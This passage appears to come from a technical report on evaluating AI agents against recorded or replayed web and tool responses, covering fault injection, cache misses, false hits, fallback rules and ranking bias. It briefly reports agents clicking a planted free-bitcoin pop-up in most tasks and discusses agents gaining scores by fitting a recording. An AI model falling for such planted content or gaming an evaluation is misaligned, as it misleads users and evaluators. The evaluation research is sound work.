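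Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025), in *WAREX*, put a proxy between the agent and the website. The proxy can delay a page, replace it with an error or insert new content, and neither the agent nor the benchmark needs any changes. A network fault in this experiment was a ten-second delay followed by an error page, and a server fault was a status code 500. In both cases, a person would simply reload the page. The agents all used GPT-4o, an old model by now, and the researchers then repeated the runs with an added instruction to refresh the page after an error. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

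| Benchmark | No fault | Network fault | Network fault, told to refresh | Server fault | Server fault, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (copies) | 12.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| REAL (copies) | 17.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| WebVoyager (live sites) | 42 | 2 | 41 | 30 | 41 |

The experiment shows that agents can differ greatly in a skill that an undisturbed copy never tests. On WebVoyager, a short instruction raised the share of tasks completed under network faults from 2% to 41%. If training had taught a new checkpoint to refresh the page, its score on a copy that never fails would have improved little or not at all. The drops are large, but they don't measure the gap between frozen and live scores, because the proxy inserted faults on purpose, presumably far more often than they occur in ordinary browsing, and WebVoyager already runs on live sites.

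Kara and colleagues also added a pop-up promising free bitcoin to the *REAL* sites. GPT-4o clicked on it in 97.3% of tasks, and the least susceptible of the three models they tried did so in 86.6%. Agents can learn to handle at least some of these problems. Kara, Faisal and Nath's 2026 version of *WAREX* reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of recovery from faults raised its recovery rate by a relative 88.9%.

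Evaluators can add such faults and still keep runs repeatable, because the proxy follows fixed rules. But a rule that makes the third page request of every run fail can be unfair, since one checkpoint may lose a search page and another the final payment. Making a particular page fail on the first visit is fairer, although an agent that never opens that page will avoid the fault.

Websites also get redesigned. Ishmam and Marino measured the effect with *TIMEWARP*, which has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs from different periods of the web. The 231 tasks and the data stay the same, so any change in score comes from the design. People completed about 97% of the tasks. The agents did much worse, and scores varied most across designs for those that worked from screenshots. Qwen-3 VL 8B scored between 2.6% and 21.4% when it used screenshots with numbered labels on the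 buttons, and between 20.4% and 27.8% when it read the page's code.

These differences can reverse a ranking. With labelled screenshots, Gemma-3 12B beat Qwen-3 VL 8B by 9.1% to 4.5% on the second design, but Qwen won by 21.4% to 14.8% on the fourth. An evaluator with a copy of only one design would have got a repeatable result but might have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others.

The most relevant result for comparing checkpoints comes from training. Ishmam and Marino trained the text model Qwen-3 4B on a teacher model's successful runs, using one design or several, and tested each version of the model on all six designs. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs:

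| Qwen-3 4B | Design 1 (oldest) | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 | Design 5 (current style) | Design 6 (minimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Trained on design 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Trained on design 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Trained on designs 1–5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

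Training on design 1 raised the agent's score on that design by one point but lowered its score on design 5 by nine points. A team that trains and tests on frozen copies of the same design can therefore report a gain even though its agent has become worse on sites that look different.

Training on five designs avoided this, and the model also improved by 6.7 points on the sixth, which it had not seen in training. The models in this experiment are small, and larger ones may cope better with a new layout. Even so, an evaluator with one working copy would probably learn more from a second design not used in training than from making the first copy more exact. Adding a design to *TIMEWARP* takes fairly little work, because it needs only new pages on top of the same program and data.

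## What happens when an agent does something the recording lacks

A recording, unlike a restored copy of a service, contains responses only to requests made during recording. Most new checkpoints will eventually make a request that wasn't recorded.

### Reworded requests, new requests and false hits

Suppose the recording for the domain task holds the whois_lookup calls for amazon.com and netflix.com. A new checkpoint might request the same record with a slightly different argument, such as "https://amazon.com/". The right response is in the recording, but the replay misses it because the request key doesn't match. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a benchmark on planning group trips, collected its stored responses by extensive crawling before the tests, but still couldn't avoid such misses because agents vary small details of the arguments, such as how they write "Beijing".

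The checkpoint might instead take an action that isn't in the recording, such as querying a different registration service. No matching rule can handle this off-log action, because the recording doesn't contain the true response.

The third possibility is a false hit, where the key is in the recording but the stored response is wrong for the present run. Loose matching rules make false hits more likely. Kamiński and colleagues return a stored result when the arguments are at least 0.75 similar to recorded ones. They compare the arguments field by field and fall back on a general measure of text similarity. By that measure alone, amazon.com and amazon.co.uk score 0.82, although they are different domains with different registration dates. Comparing meanings instead of letters can also produce false hits. *Cortex* (2025), a caching system for agents, warns that this might match "apple nutrition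 facts" with "Apple stock price analysis".

*Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) measured this kind of error on 10,000 artificial shopping instructions. When the instructions differed only in details such as the item, its cache supplied a response to more than 97% of them, and about 2% were false hits. When the verbs also varied, the cache supplied a response to 84%, and a larger share of those responses were wrong. The responses were model replies rather than tool outputs, so these figures are only a rough guide to how a tool recording would perform.

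### A false hit in a shopping cart

Better text matching can't prevent false hits when the agent's earlier actions change the right response. Suppose the recorded agent put item X in a shopping cart and then looked at the cart, while a new checkpoint prefers item Y:

```
Recorded   add_to_cart {"item": "X"}   ->  "added"
           view_cart {}                ->  X, quantity 1

New        add_to_cart {"item": "Y"}   ->  no stored response
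           view_cart {}                ->  X, quantity 1
```

The two view_cart requests are identical, and each is the first of its kind in its run. A key that combines content with occurrence number therefore matches them, and the replay returns a cart containing X. On the real site, the response would depend on both the request and the current state of the cart. The replay instead returns the response for the cart as it was in the recorded run, regardless of what the new agent has done.

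The log records the call that added Y as a miss. Whether the fallback returns an error or a made-up confirmation, the cart page then misleads the agent by showing X, which it never added. After a made-up confirmation, the agent also expects to see Y. A careful agent may try to remove X and add Y again, which produces more misses and may use up its steps, while a careless one may go straight to the checkout, where the stored page confirms an order for X.

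After a miss, it is safer to distrust every later hit that could depend on the missed change. The failed attempt to add Y casts doubt on the cart, the checkout and the order history, but not on the page with the shop's opening hours. An evaluator who only counts misses would see one miss followed by a hit and might conclude that the replay had mostly worked.

The whole-history matching of Vijaya Kumar and colleagues rules out this error, but it often finds no match. Average hit rates were 14–25% on terminal tasks, 33% on database queries and 64% on questions about videos, where only two of the tools change anything. These rates come from repeated attempts by one model in training, and two different checkpoints would probably share fewer histories. After a miss, their system can also run the tool in a copy of the sandbox, which an evaluator with only a recording can't do.

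### How long a run stays covered

A run is covered if every call in it finds a stored response. If each call does so with probability h, independently of the others, a run of T calls is covered with probability h^T:

| Hit probability per call | 3 calls | 10 calls | 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 73% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 86% | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 97% | 90% | 61% |
| 0.998 | 99% | 98% | 90% |

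With a hit rate of 95%, only about 8% of 50-call runs have no misses. For 90% of runs to have no misses, the hit rate would have to be about 99.8%. Similarly, if 2% of responses are false hits, about 64% of 50-call runs contain at least one.

Treating misses as independent is only a first approximation, because they cluster once an agent has left the recorded path. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) measured how quickly two runs diverge on websites. The experimenters removed the agent's chosen action from its list of options and ran the model again. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs in only 28% of cases. The word overlap between the two pages, where 1 means they contain the same words, had already fallen to 0.52.

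Gonuguntla switched models partway through recorded runs and measured how many of the remaining recorded actions the new model repeated before its first different action. When the switch came 30% of the way through, the average was only 3% or 8%, depending on which model took over. At 70%, the averages were 34% and 39%. Even when the same model continued its own run from the 30% point, it repeated an average of 27% for one model and 74% for the other. Gonuguntla compared exact command texts, so a lookup key that tolerates rewording would let the recording cover runs for longer.

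Because misses cluster, the average hit rate is a poor guide to coverage, which depends on the hit rate of agents still on the recorded path. Suppose a call hits with probability 0.98 as long as every earlier call has hit, and with probability 0.30 after the first miss. Over 50 calls, the average hit rate is about 73%. Estimating coverage as 0.73^50 gives less than one run in a million, but the true share is 0.98^50, or 36%.

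Differences between tasks have a similar effect. If calls always hit on half the tasks and hit 90% of the time on the other half, the average hit rate is 95%. About half of all 50-call runs then have no misses, compared with 8% if every call had an independent 95% chance of hitting. Evaluators should therefore report, for each checkpoint, the share of runs without a miss and the step at which the first miss usually occurs.

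### Estimating the value of choices from a log

Website operators have a version of this problem when they want to test a new recommendation policy on old logs. A log shows whether a visitor clicked on the article that the site displayed, but not whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different one. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, describe a replay method that solves it. The site must first collect a log in which it chose each article at random, with equal probability, from K candidates. The evaluator then proceeds as follows:

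1. Take the next visit in the log and let the new policy choose an article for that visitor.
2. If the policy chooses the article that the site displayed, keep the visit and note whether the visitor clicked.
3. If it chooses another article, discard the visit and leave the policy's history unchanged.
4. At the end, divide the number of clicks by the number of visits kept.

Let π(x) be the article that the policy chooses for visitor x, and let r(x, a) be 1 if this visitor would click on article a and 0 otherwise. The random choice in the log equals π(x) with probability 1/K, whoever the visitor is and whatever they would click on. Per logged visit, the evaluator therefore expects

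visits kept = 1/K

clicks kept = (1/K) × E[r(x, π(x))]

Dividing the second line by the first gives E[r(x, π(x))], the click rate the policy would have had on the live site. In a log of fixed length, the number of visits kept depends partly on chance, so the estimate can be slightly off, but its error shrinks as the log grows.

The method depends on the site having chosen articles at random. If it had shown football articles only to football fans, a new policy that shows football to everyone would match the log only on visits by fans, and its estimated click rate would be much too high. An ordinary recording of an agent has the same defect, because the agent chose each call for a reason rather than at random.

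Li and colleagues tested the method on Yahoo's front page with about 40 million visits from ten days in November 2009. The estimated click rates, both per article and per day, were close to those of a policy that ran live on other visitors in the same period. The site had about 20 articles to choose from at a time, so the method discards around 19 of every 20 visits, which still left about 2 million to use.

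Discarding mismatches becomes impractical when choices come in sequences. The article shown to one visitor doesn't affect what the next visitor wants, so the evaluator can keep or discard each visit separately. In an agent's run, every call can affect what comes after it, so the evaluator can keep a run only if all its calls match. If the logged agent chose randomly among 10 options at each of 5 steps, 1 in 100,000 runs would match. A log of 40 million such runs would leave about 400 usable ones, and if the runs had ten steps, it would probably leave none. Real agents have far more than ten options because they write their tool calls as free text.

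Instead of discarding runs, one can weight them. This method, importance sampling, multiplies the score of each recorded run by

w = ∏ p_new(a(t) | history) / p_old(a(t) | history)

so that a run counts for more if the new checkpoint is more likely than the old one to produce it. The average is unbiased as long as the old checkpoint had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. But the weights soon become extremely uneven. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and that a common variant with less variance doesn't escape this. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls the problem the "curse of horizon" and points out that it arises even when the evaluator wants to assess just one policy.

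How much this matters depends on how similar the checkpoints are. Suppose that at each step the ratio of the two probabilities is either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chance. The average squared ratio is then 1.25 for one step and 1.25^50, or about 70,000, for 50 steps. By the usual rule of thumb, 70,000 recorded runs would carry as much information as one new run. With ratios of 1.1 and 0.9, the 50-step figure is only 1.6, so recorded runs would carry more than half as much information as the same number of new runs. Importance sampling might therefore work for two nearly identical checkpoints.

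Gonuguntla doubts that it would work for agents that switch between models, because the old model assigns almost no probability to most of the texts the new one would write. She leaves designing a better estimator to future work. She also tested a cruder shortcut, which predicts the result of switching models mid-run from the second model's own complete run on the same task. It missed all three successes that occurred and predicted two that didn't. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of these five cases, though there are so few cases because the models solved very few tasks.

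### Firefly's staged lookup

*Firefly*, the dataset that contains the domain task, comes with the most detailed published account of what happens to an agent's calls under replay. Lu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore real tools, stored every call and response, and wrote tasks whose answers are in the stored responses. Their simulator then handles each new call in stages:

1. A program looks for a stored call with exactly the same input and, if it finds one, returns the stored output unchanged.
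2. Otherwise, the program retrieves the most similar stored calls and passes them to a language model. If nothing is similar, it returns an error.
3. If the model judges that the new call means the same as a stored one, the simulator returns the stored output unchanged.
4. If the new call differs in a minor detail, such as asking for CSV where the stored call asked for JSON, the model writes a response based on the stored outputs.
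5. If the new call differs in meaning from all the retrieved calls, the agent gets an error.

The search prioritizes calls from the task's reference solution, because tools such as weather services return different results each time and the reference answer comes from one particular response.

The 124,765 calls that the untrained model, Qwen3-4B, and its 15 later checkpoints made on the 200 test tasks had these outcomes:

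| Outcome | Share of calls | What the agent received |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 33.1% | The stored output |
| Match in meaning, according to the language model | 18.4% | The stored output |
| Minor difference | 13.8% | A generated response, typically about 80 characters long |
| Different meaning | 34.7% | An error |
| No similar call in the recording | 0.0% | An error |

Lu and colleagues emphasise that 78.9% of the responses delivered were real stored outputs, but that share excludes errors, and more than a third of all calls ended in an error. No call failed for lack of similar stored calls, so the recording seems to cover every tool these agents used. The refusals concerned what the agents asked the tools to do.

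The test conditions also favoured the recording. Lu and colleagues kept 240 of roughly 3,000 servers and excluded any that needed a login or kept state between calls, so the shopping-cart error should rarely occur. The reference solutions are short, averaging three calls. A recording of tools that keep state, or of longer tasks, would probably do worse. The table can't show how many of the 18.4% and 13.8% were false hits.

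### Do refusals fall only on wrong calls?

An agent that finds a valid solution outside the recording gets an error. Lu and colleagues acknowledge this risk but argue that it is small. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify every call by how far it deviated from the stored calls. In successful runs, 75.8% of calls matched exactly, 10.4% were minor deviations and 13.8% were major ones. In failed runs, 66.8% of calls were major deviations. They conclude that most of the errors fall on calls that were wrong anyway, such as a lookup of the wrong company.

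This doesn't follow, because a refused call can itself cause the failure. Imagine 100 runs. In 30, the agent follows the recorded path and succeeds. In 20, it takes a different path that would have worked on the live services, but it receives errors and fails. In the other 50, it makes a real mistake and fails. Major deviations then occur only in failed runs, as the argument assumes, yet the simulator has wrongly failed 20 of the 50 runs that would have succeeded on the live services. The figures would look the same if all 70 failures had been the agent's own fault.

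The major deviations in successful runs also don't support the researchers' suggestion that alternative paths work in the simulator. Under the simulator's rules, a call that differs in meaning from everything stored should get an error. Many of these runs may have succeeded because the agent returned to the recorded path after the error, which would mean that an error doesn't always end a run.

Lu and colleagues' remaining argument is that the untrained model shows the same link between deviation and failure, so the errors did not selectively shape the trained one. But valid paths outside the recording would produce the same link in any model. They also repeated the scoring with other language models in the simulator, and the training curve kept its shape, but all of these versions used the same recording and so lacked the same paths.

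Human judgements of failed runs would be better evidence, and Kamiński and colleagues collected some for their benchmark. Annotators made 975 judgements of 750 results from one model. In 461 of these cases the scoring program had recorded a failure, and the annotators would have passed 230 of them, about half. They rejected only 26 of the 514 cases that the program had passed. Missing responses don't explain all 230 disagreements, because the scoring rules can also be too strict when the replay works. But with half of the failures in dispute, a failed run is not reliable proof that the agent's approach was wrong. Kamiński and colleagues checked only one model, so they also can't say whether this strictness lowers all models' scores equally or changes their ranking.

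A direct test for *Firefly* would be to send a random sample of the refused calls from failed runs to the live services and have a person judge whether the agent could have solved the task with the responses. This would work for registration dates, which rarely change, but not for yesterday's weather.

### Why a recording favours the agent that made it

When the replay refuses actions that the recording lacks, a checkpoint that acts like the recording agent gets fewer refusals, and this can reverse a ranking. If refusals affected all checkpoints equally, they would lower every score without changing the ranking.

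Suppose each task has two equally good routes and the recording contains only one. Checkpoint A made the recording. It takes the recorded route in 80% of runs and solves 70% of tasks on the live services, whichever route it takes. Checkpoint B has learned to use the other route more often. It takes the recorded one in 50% of runs and solves 80% of tasks live. If every run on the missing route fails, the replayed scores are

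A: 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%

B: 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%

The better checkpoint loses by 16 points, and repeating the test will keep giving the same result. The 20% of A's runs and 50% of B's that left the recording might have succeeded or failed. Without other information, A's true success rate could be anywhere from 56% to 76%, and B's from 40% to 90%, so an evaluator can't tell from the recording which is better. A large difference in miss rates between two checkpoints is therefore a warning that the comparison may be biased. Recording several agents, or choosing a different fallback, can reduce the bias.

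In many tests of agents on smartphone apps, the evaluator shows the agent a recorded screenshot and counts its next action as correct only if it matches the recorded one. For *MobiBench*, Im, Jo and colleagues (2025) had people mark every valid action at each step of 508 such tasks, and they found 2.95 per step on average. Accepting only the recorded action lowered agents' scores by up to 16 points. *MobiBench* accepts any of the marked actions, then moves on to the next recorded screenshot as if the agent had taken the recorded action. Its verdicts agreed with those of human evaluators in 94.7% of cases. Because the agent never sees the consequences of an unrecorded choice, the method can't test whether it would have coped with them.

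Scoring by similarity to a recording can also reward a checkpoint for getting worse. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a paper on training agents that operate apps and websites, gives an example with a single decision. The table shows the probability of each action before and after a change in the model:

| | Recorded action | Other valid action | Invalid action | Score by matching | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
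| Before | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| After | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The matching score doubles because the model takes the recorded action more often. The true success rate falls from 90% to 50% because most of the probability lost by the other valid action goes to the invalid one.

Replay of tool calls is less strict than this, since the agent can continue after a deviation, but the recording still limits which valid actions work. In one of Kamiński and colleagues' tasks, the agent needs a year of share prices. The scoring rules accept either of two tools, download and get_price_history, but the recorded agent used only download, so a call to get_price_history would return an error.

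The same benchmark allows a partial test of the bias, because models from several families created its tasks. On average, models scored only 0.5 points higher on tasks from their own family than on the rest, but individual models differed widely in both directions. For example, glm-5.1 scored 71.9% on its own family's tasks and 46.4% on the others, while minimax-m3 scored 24.0% and 43.0%. Removing each model's own-family tasks barely changed the ranking, although glm-5.1 fell from second to third.

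This is reassuring for leaderboards that compare many models on recordings from many sources, but it is weaker evidence about comparisons between checkpoints. Two models from one family may have been trained quite differently and may use tools differently, whereas a checkpoint and its immediate successor share nearly all their habits. If the older checkpoint made the whole recording, its advantage could be larger than any found by comparing model families.

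Training an agent inside a recording can introduce the bias even when another model made the recording. An agent that receives errors whenever it leaves the recorded paths has a reason to stay on them, and Lu and colleagues concede that this may have narrowed their model's behaviour. After training in the *Firefly* simulator, their 4-billion-parameter model rose from 28.1% to 41.5% on the test tasks, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 42.2% without training there. The smaller model also improved on tests outside *Firefly*, such as MCP-Atlas, where it rose from 19.4% to 26.0%, so it learned something general about using tools. But Lu and colleagues compared it with Sonnet only on *Firefly*, where part of its gain may come from learning which requests the recording contains.

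## Rules for handling a missing response

Every replay system needs a fallback, a rule for handling requests that have no stored response. The choice of rule can determine which checkpoint scores highest. The system can end the run, return an error, serve the nearest stored response or call the live service. The evaluator can also exclude the task afterwards, or make a new recording and rerun every checkpoint.

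### Ending the run

In *World of Bits*, Shi and colleagues ended the episode with zero reward whenever an agent made a request that no demonstrator had made. If rewards are never negative, the resulting score is a lower bound on what the agent would have earned on the real website. Let R be the reward that a run would have earned there. A run without a miss earns R in the replay too, and a run with a miss earns 0, so

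average replayed reward = E[R] − P(miss) × E[R | miss]

The subtracted term can't be negative, so on average the replay can only understate the agent's reward.

This lower bound holds only if every hit is correct, since a false hit can turn a failed run into a success. It also fails if rewards can be negative. Suppose a shopping test deducts a point for buying the wrong item. A run that would have bought the wrong item but stops at a missing response just before checkout scores 0 instead of −1, so the replayed score is too high. Safety tests have the same problem, because an agent whose run ends early has less time to do harm.

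One option is to choose the pessimistic assumption separately for each measure. For example, when the grader can't reach a verdict on a run, *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) counts the run as a failure under a safety rule, but under a quality rule it leaves the run out of the score and reports it separately. The same policy would make sense for runs with missing responses.

### An example with 100 tasks

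Suppose two checkpoints each attempt the same 100 tasks once, and any miss ends the run:

| | Solved | Failed without a miss | Ended by a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 60 | 36 | 4 |
| Checkpoint B | 54 | 26 | 20 |

If misses count as failures, checkpoint A leads checkpoint B by 60 solved tasks to 54. If the evaluator instead excludes each checkpoint's tasks with a miss, B leads, having solved 54 of 80 (67.5%) to A's 60 of 96 (62.5%).

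Neither figure shows which checkpoint is better, because nobody knows how the 24 interrupted runs would have ended. On the live services, A would have solved between 60 and 64 tasks and B between 54 and 74, so B could be anywhere from 10 tasks worse than A to 14 tasks better. A is certain to be better only if its lower bound is above B's upper bound. If B had 5 misses instead of 20, for example, it could have solved at most 59 tasks, and A would have solved more however the interrupted runs ended.

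The evaluator can work out what would have to be true for B to be better. If a share q of the interrupted runs would have succeeded, and q is the same for both checkpoints, their totals are equal when

60 + 4q = 54 + 20q

which gives q = 0.375. B is better if more than 37.5% of the interrupted runs would have succeeded. Counting misses as failures assumes that none would have. Excluding them assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the checkpoint's other runs, which is probably too generous, since difficult tasks tend to need more calls and so have more chances to miss. A person could read a sample of the interrupted runs and judge whether the agent was on a reasonable path, which may be enough to tell whether q is nearer to 10% or to 60%.

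### Excluding the task

Another flaw in excluding each checkpoint's own misses is that A and B are scored on different tasks. Suppose A's 4 missed tasks are among B's 20, and A solved only 4 of the other 16, which are hard. On the 80 tasks that both checkpoints finished without a miss, A solved 56 and B solved 54, so A is ahead again. With the same totals in the table, if A had solved 12 of those 16 tasks, it would have solved only 48 of the 80, and B would lead.

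Comparing the checkpoints on the tasks that both finished is the better method, but the set of tasks then depends on which checkpoints are compared. Adding a third can remove more tasks and so change the ranking of the first two. Excluding tasks also leaves a larger share of short ones, because longer runs are more likely to contain a miss, so a checkpoint that has improved on long tasks will lose part of its advantage.

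Exclusion is safer when the evaluator decides on it before testing any new checkpoint. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) required recorded software-repair runs to be exactly repeatable, and 80 of the 111 it tried were. Most of the others printed values that change every time, such as random tokens. The experimenters dropped these runs instead of patching them, reasoning that continuing from a different state would measure a different history. They then drew replacements from the same categories of runs in a fixed order and reported the losses. Such exclusions can still make the remaining sample unusual, but they can't favour one new checkpoint over another based on how the checkpoints behaved in the test.

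Agents that learn while in use raise a further difficulty, which researchers first noticed with recommendation algorithms. With 20 articles to choose from, the replay method for news sites described earlier gives a learning algorithm feedback on only about one visit in 20. The news and the readers' interests still change at their usual pace, so they change about 20 times faster relative to the feedback the algorithm receives. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) calls this "time acceleration" and considers it the likely reason an algorithm that ignored all information about the reader won a competition scored by replay. An agent that learns from each task would have a similar problem if the evaluator discarded its interrupted runs and the experience gained in them.

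### Returning an error

Returning an error when a response is missing lets the agent try something else. The simulator of Lu and colleagues, for example, returns an error for calls that differ in meaning from every stored call. If rewards aren't negative, this rule can't lower the score compared with ending the run, because the two rules give the same result until the first miss and the agent may recover after it.

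However, the score is no longer a lower bound. For example, an agent might try to delete the wrong customer from a database. The recording doesn't contain that deletion, so the agent gets an error, looks at the list again and picks the right customer. On the live service, the deletion would have gone through and the agent would have failed the task.

The form of the error also affects what happens next. Playwright, a program for controlling web browsers, can abort any request that is missing from the recording, according to its guide. The agent's harness may treat the aborted request as a network fault and repeat it until time runs out. Mozilla modified the proxy in its browser tests to return status code 404, "Not Found", instead of cutting off the request. That avoids the wait, but an agent that gets a 404 for a hotel's page may conclude that the hotel has closed.

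An empty result is probably the worst choice, because it looks like real information. Song gives an example from ordinary software, a function that divides electricity demand among data centres. When one site's record was missing, the simpler of two versions treated that site's spare capacity as zero and reported a 200-kilowatt shortage that may not have existed. A language model that receives an empty list of flights can similarly conclude that there are none. The fallback should make clear that the lookup failed.

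Guo and colleagues provide some evidence on how much this choice affects scores. Failure messages from disabled tools lowered success rates considerably. When a language model wrote the responses instead, scores stayed within the normal variation, even with half of the tools disabled. But a stable score doesn't show that the responses were true, because an agent can complete a task convincingly with an exchange rate that the model invented.

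### Serving the nearest stored response

Returning the response to the most similar stored request recovers many reworded requests but produces more false hits. Some of these mislead the agent, but others correct its mistakes. In the domain task, a checkpoint might misspell the second domain as "netflx.com". The live service would return the record of another domain or none at all. In the replay, the nearest stored request is the one for netflix.com, so the checkpoint receives the 1997 record and gives the right answer. A checkpoint that makes errors in its arguments can therefore score as well as one that doesn't. Evaluators who use this fallback should log its responses separately from exact hits, or the reported miss rate will be close to zero.

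### Calling the live service

A live call returns a true response to any request the service supports, but it brings back the drift that replay was meant to remove, and agents with more misses are more exposed to it. If the misses in the 100-task example had gone to the live services, 20 of B's runs would have depended on the state of those services that day, compared with 4 of A's. Within a run, the agent may see a stored hotel list from March and then a live booking page from June with different prices. Live calls that change something, such as a booking, also change it on the real service.

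Some tools make live calls unless the user tells them not to. In *Block or fail all requests not in the replay?*, a forum thread about the web proxy mitmproxy, a developer replays a recording and finds that every other website still opens normally. A setting that cuts off requests without a match solved the problem. Playwright's *Page.RouteFromHAROptions* lists two values for handling a request missing from the recording, "abort" and "fallback". "Fallback" sends the request to the network, so an evaluator who picks it by name alone will be running a partly live test.

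Calling the live tool after a miss is reasonable for tools that only read facts that rarely change, such as registration dates. The evaluator should then alternate runs of the two checkpoints on the same day and log every live call. Running the tool after a miss works even better when the tools are in the evaluator's own sandbox. Vijaya Kumar and colleagues find the longest recorded sequence of calls that matches the start of the current run, restore the snapshot saved at its end and run only the remaining calls. If that snapshot doesn't exist, they run all the calls from the start in a new sandbox.

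### Write-back and the order of testing

The virtual server that Guo and colleagues built for *StableToolBench* combines several of these rules. It handles each request as follows:

1. It looks for the same API and arguments in the cache and returns the stored response if there is one.
2. If there isn't, it calls the real API.
3. If the real API is unavailable, a language model writes a response, based on the API's documentation and up to five stored calls.
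4. It saves the new response in the cache, whether it came from the API or from the language model.

The last step, write-back, makes the server cheaper and more stable over time, because the same request never needs a second live or simulated call. But the first agent tested also changes the environment for the next one. Suppose checkpoint A runs first and requests the exchange rate for a certain date while the API is down. The language model makes up a rate of 1.12, and the server saves it. When checkpoint B makes the same request an hour later, the API is working again, but B gets 1.12 from the cache. If B had gone first, both checkpoints might have received the real rate.

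The order of the runs also affects which requests hit the cache. After A's runs, the cache contains the calls A tends to make, so a rerun of A will find most of its responses stored, while B depends more on what the live API or the language model returns that day.

*StableToolBench*'s own figures show how large this effect can become. By February 2024 the cache had 164,980 entries, of which 136,592, or 83%, came from the researchers' new experiments. They measured hit rates for eight combinations of model and search strategy, with the cache held fixed during each measurement:

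| Version of the cache | Four agents whose earlier runs were in the cache | Four newer agents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial (ToolBench's own data) | 11.6–11.7% | 11.4–11.8% |
| Intermediate (92% of the final entries) | 34.5–36.2% | 34.5–35.1% |
| Final | 96.5–97.0% | 75.8–91.4% |

With the initial cache, the two groups had almost the same hit rates. With the final one, the older agents' hit rates were 5 to 21 percentage points higher. Most of the increase came from the last 8% of entries, presumably because these came from runs on the test tasks. The size of a cache therefore doesn't reliably indicate how well it covers a test. Guo and colleagues cite the newer agents' high hit rates as evidence of stability, which is fair for a leaderboard of very different models. But a gap this large would be a serious problem when comparing two checkpoints whose scores are only a point or two apart.

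Researchers still use the benchmark. *From Relevance to Validity* (2026), a study of methods for choosing tools, ran four agents through 600 cases each on *StableToolBench*'s local cached service. The study allowed only read-only requests and notes that its results concern virtual APIs rather than live ones.

Write-back is easy to switch on by accident. VCR.py, the Python version of the VCR library, raises an error by default when a request isn't in an existing cassette, but its "new_episodes" mode lets the request through and records it. Write-back does less harm in the system of Vijaya Kumar and colleagues, because each saved result comes from actually running the tool and the system reuses it only when the history of calls matches.

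### Keeping generated responses out of the recording

*GroupTravelBench* handles misses in a way that avoids most of these problems. Its recording holds 253,533 responses from ten travel tools. After a miss, the system finds the eight most similar stored calls and gives them to a language model, which writes a response in the same format. The system saves this response in a separate file and leaves the main cache unchanged, so the cache contains only real responses and doesn't depend on who was tested first. The researchers can later send the missed calls to the real services and add the true responses to a new version. (The next section deals with how such simulators work and how far one can trust them.)

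Two checkpoints can still make the same missed request and get different generated responses, since a language model's output can vary even at temperature zero. The evaluator could fix this by storing each generated response in a second, clearly labelled cache and serving it to every checkpoint that makes the same request. As long as the model generating the responses sees only the request and the frozen recording, the order in which checkpoints are tested has no systematic effect.

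Hit rates on this benchmark are low, ranging from 37.7% for GPT-5.1 to 66.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so a rule that ended or excluded every run with a miss would leave almost nothing to compare. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has a much lower miss rate than GPT-5.1, but it makes about 34 calls per task compared with 12, so it receives more generated responses, about 11 per task compared with 8. Evaluators should report both the miss rate and the number of misses per task.

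To test the fallback, the researchers reran four models with live calls. Group utility, a measure of how well the plan suits the travellers, changed by at most 0.07 points, and the average of the other measures changed by at most 0.55. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had reported similar agreement on an earlier benchmark for single travellers. Its scores differed by 0.11 to 0.31 points between the two conditions, while the standard deviation between repeated runs was 0.19 to 0.81.

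These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. In the online mode that *GroupTravelBench* describes, the system still checks the cache first, so the two conditions differ only in the responses to missed calls. The grading may also be insensitive to false responses. The language-model judge checks whether each price in the plan can be traced to a tool's response, and an invented price from the fallback passes that check as easily as a real one. Small changes in two models' scores can also add up to a larger change in the gap between them if one score rises and the other falls. In Cheng and colleagues' test, Qwen-Plus led GPT-5.1 by 1.25 points with the fallback and 1.60 with live tools. That 0.35-point difference could easily be chance, but two neighbouring checkpoints may differ by no more than that.

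### Recording again and pooling

The most thorough remedy is to record the missing responses and rerun every checkpoint, as Song requires whenever test cases are revised. Rerunning only the checkpoint that had the misses would give it a recording partly tailored to its own requests. The old checkpoint's weights must still be available, so if an agent keeps learning in use, its weights need to be saved before they are overwritten.

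A good way to make the new recording is to pool calls from all the checkpoints in the comparison:

1. Run every checkpoint on the live services the same number of times, alternating between them over as short a period as possible.
2. Merge the stored responses. If two runs received different responses to the same request, keep one according to a rule chosen in advance, such as the earliest.
3. Check the result for stored errors and freeze it.
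4. Run every checkpoint again on the frozen recording, and use only these runs for the comparison.

The live runs in step 1 already compare the checkpoints side by side, which may be enough for a single quick comparison. Recording is useful when the evaluator wants many repeated runs or wants to repeat the test later.

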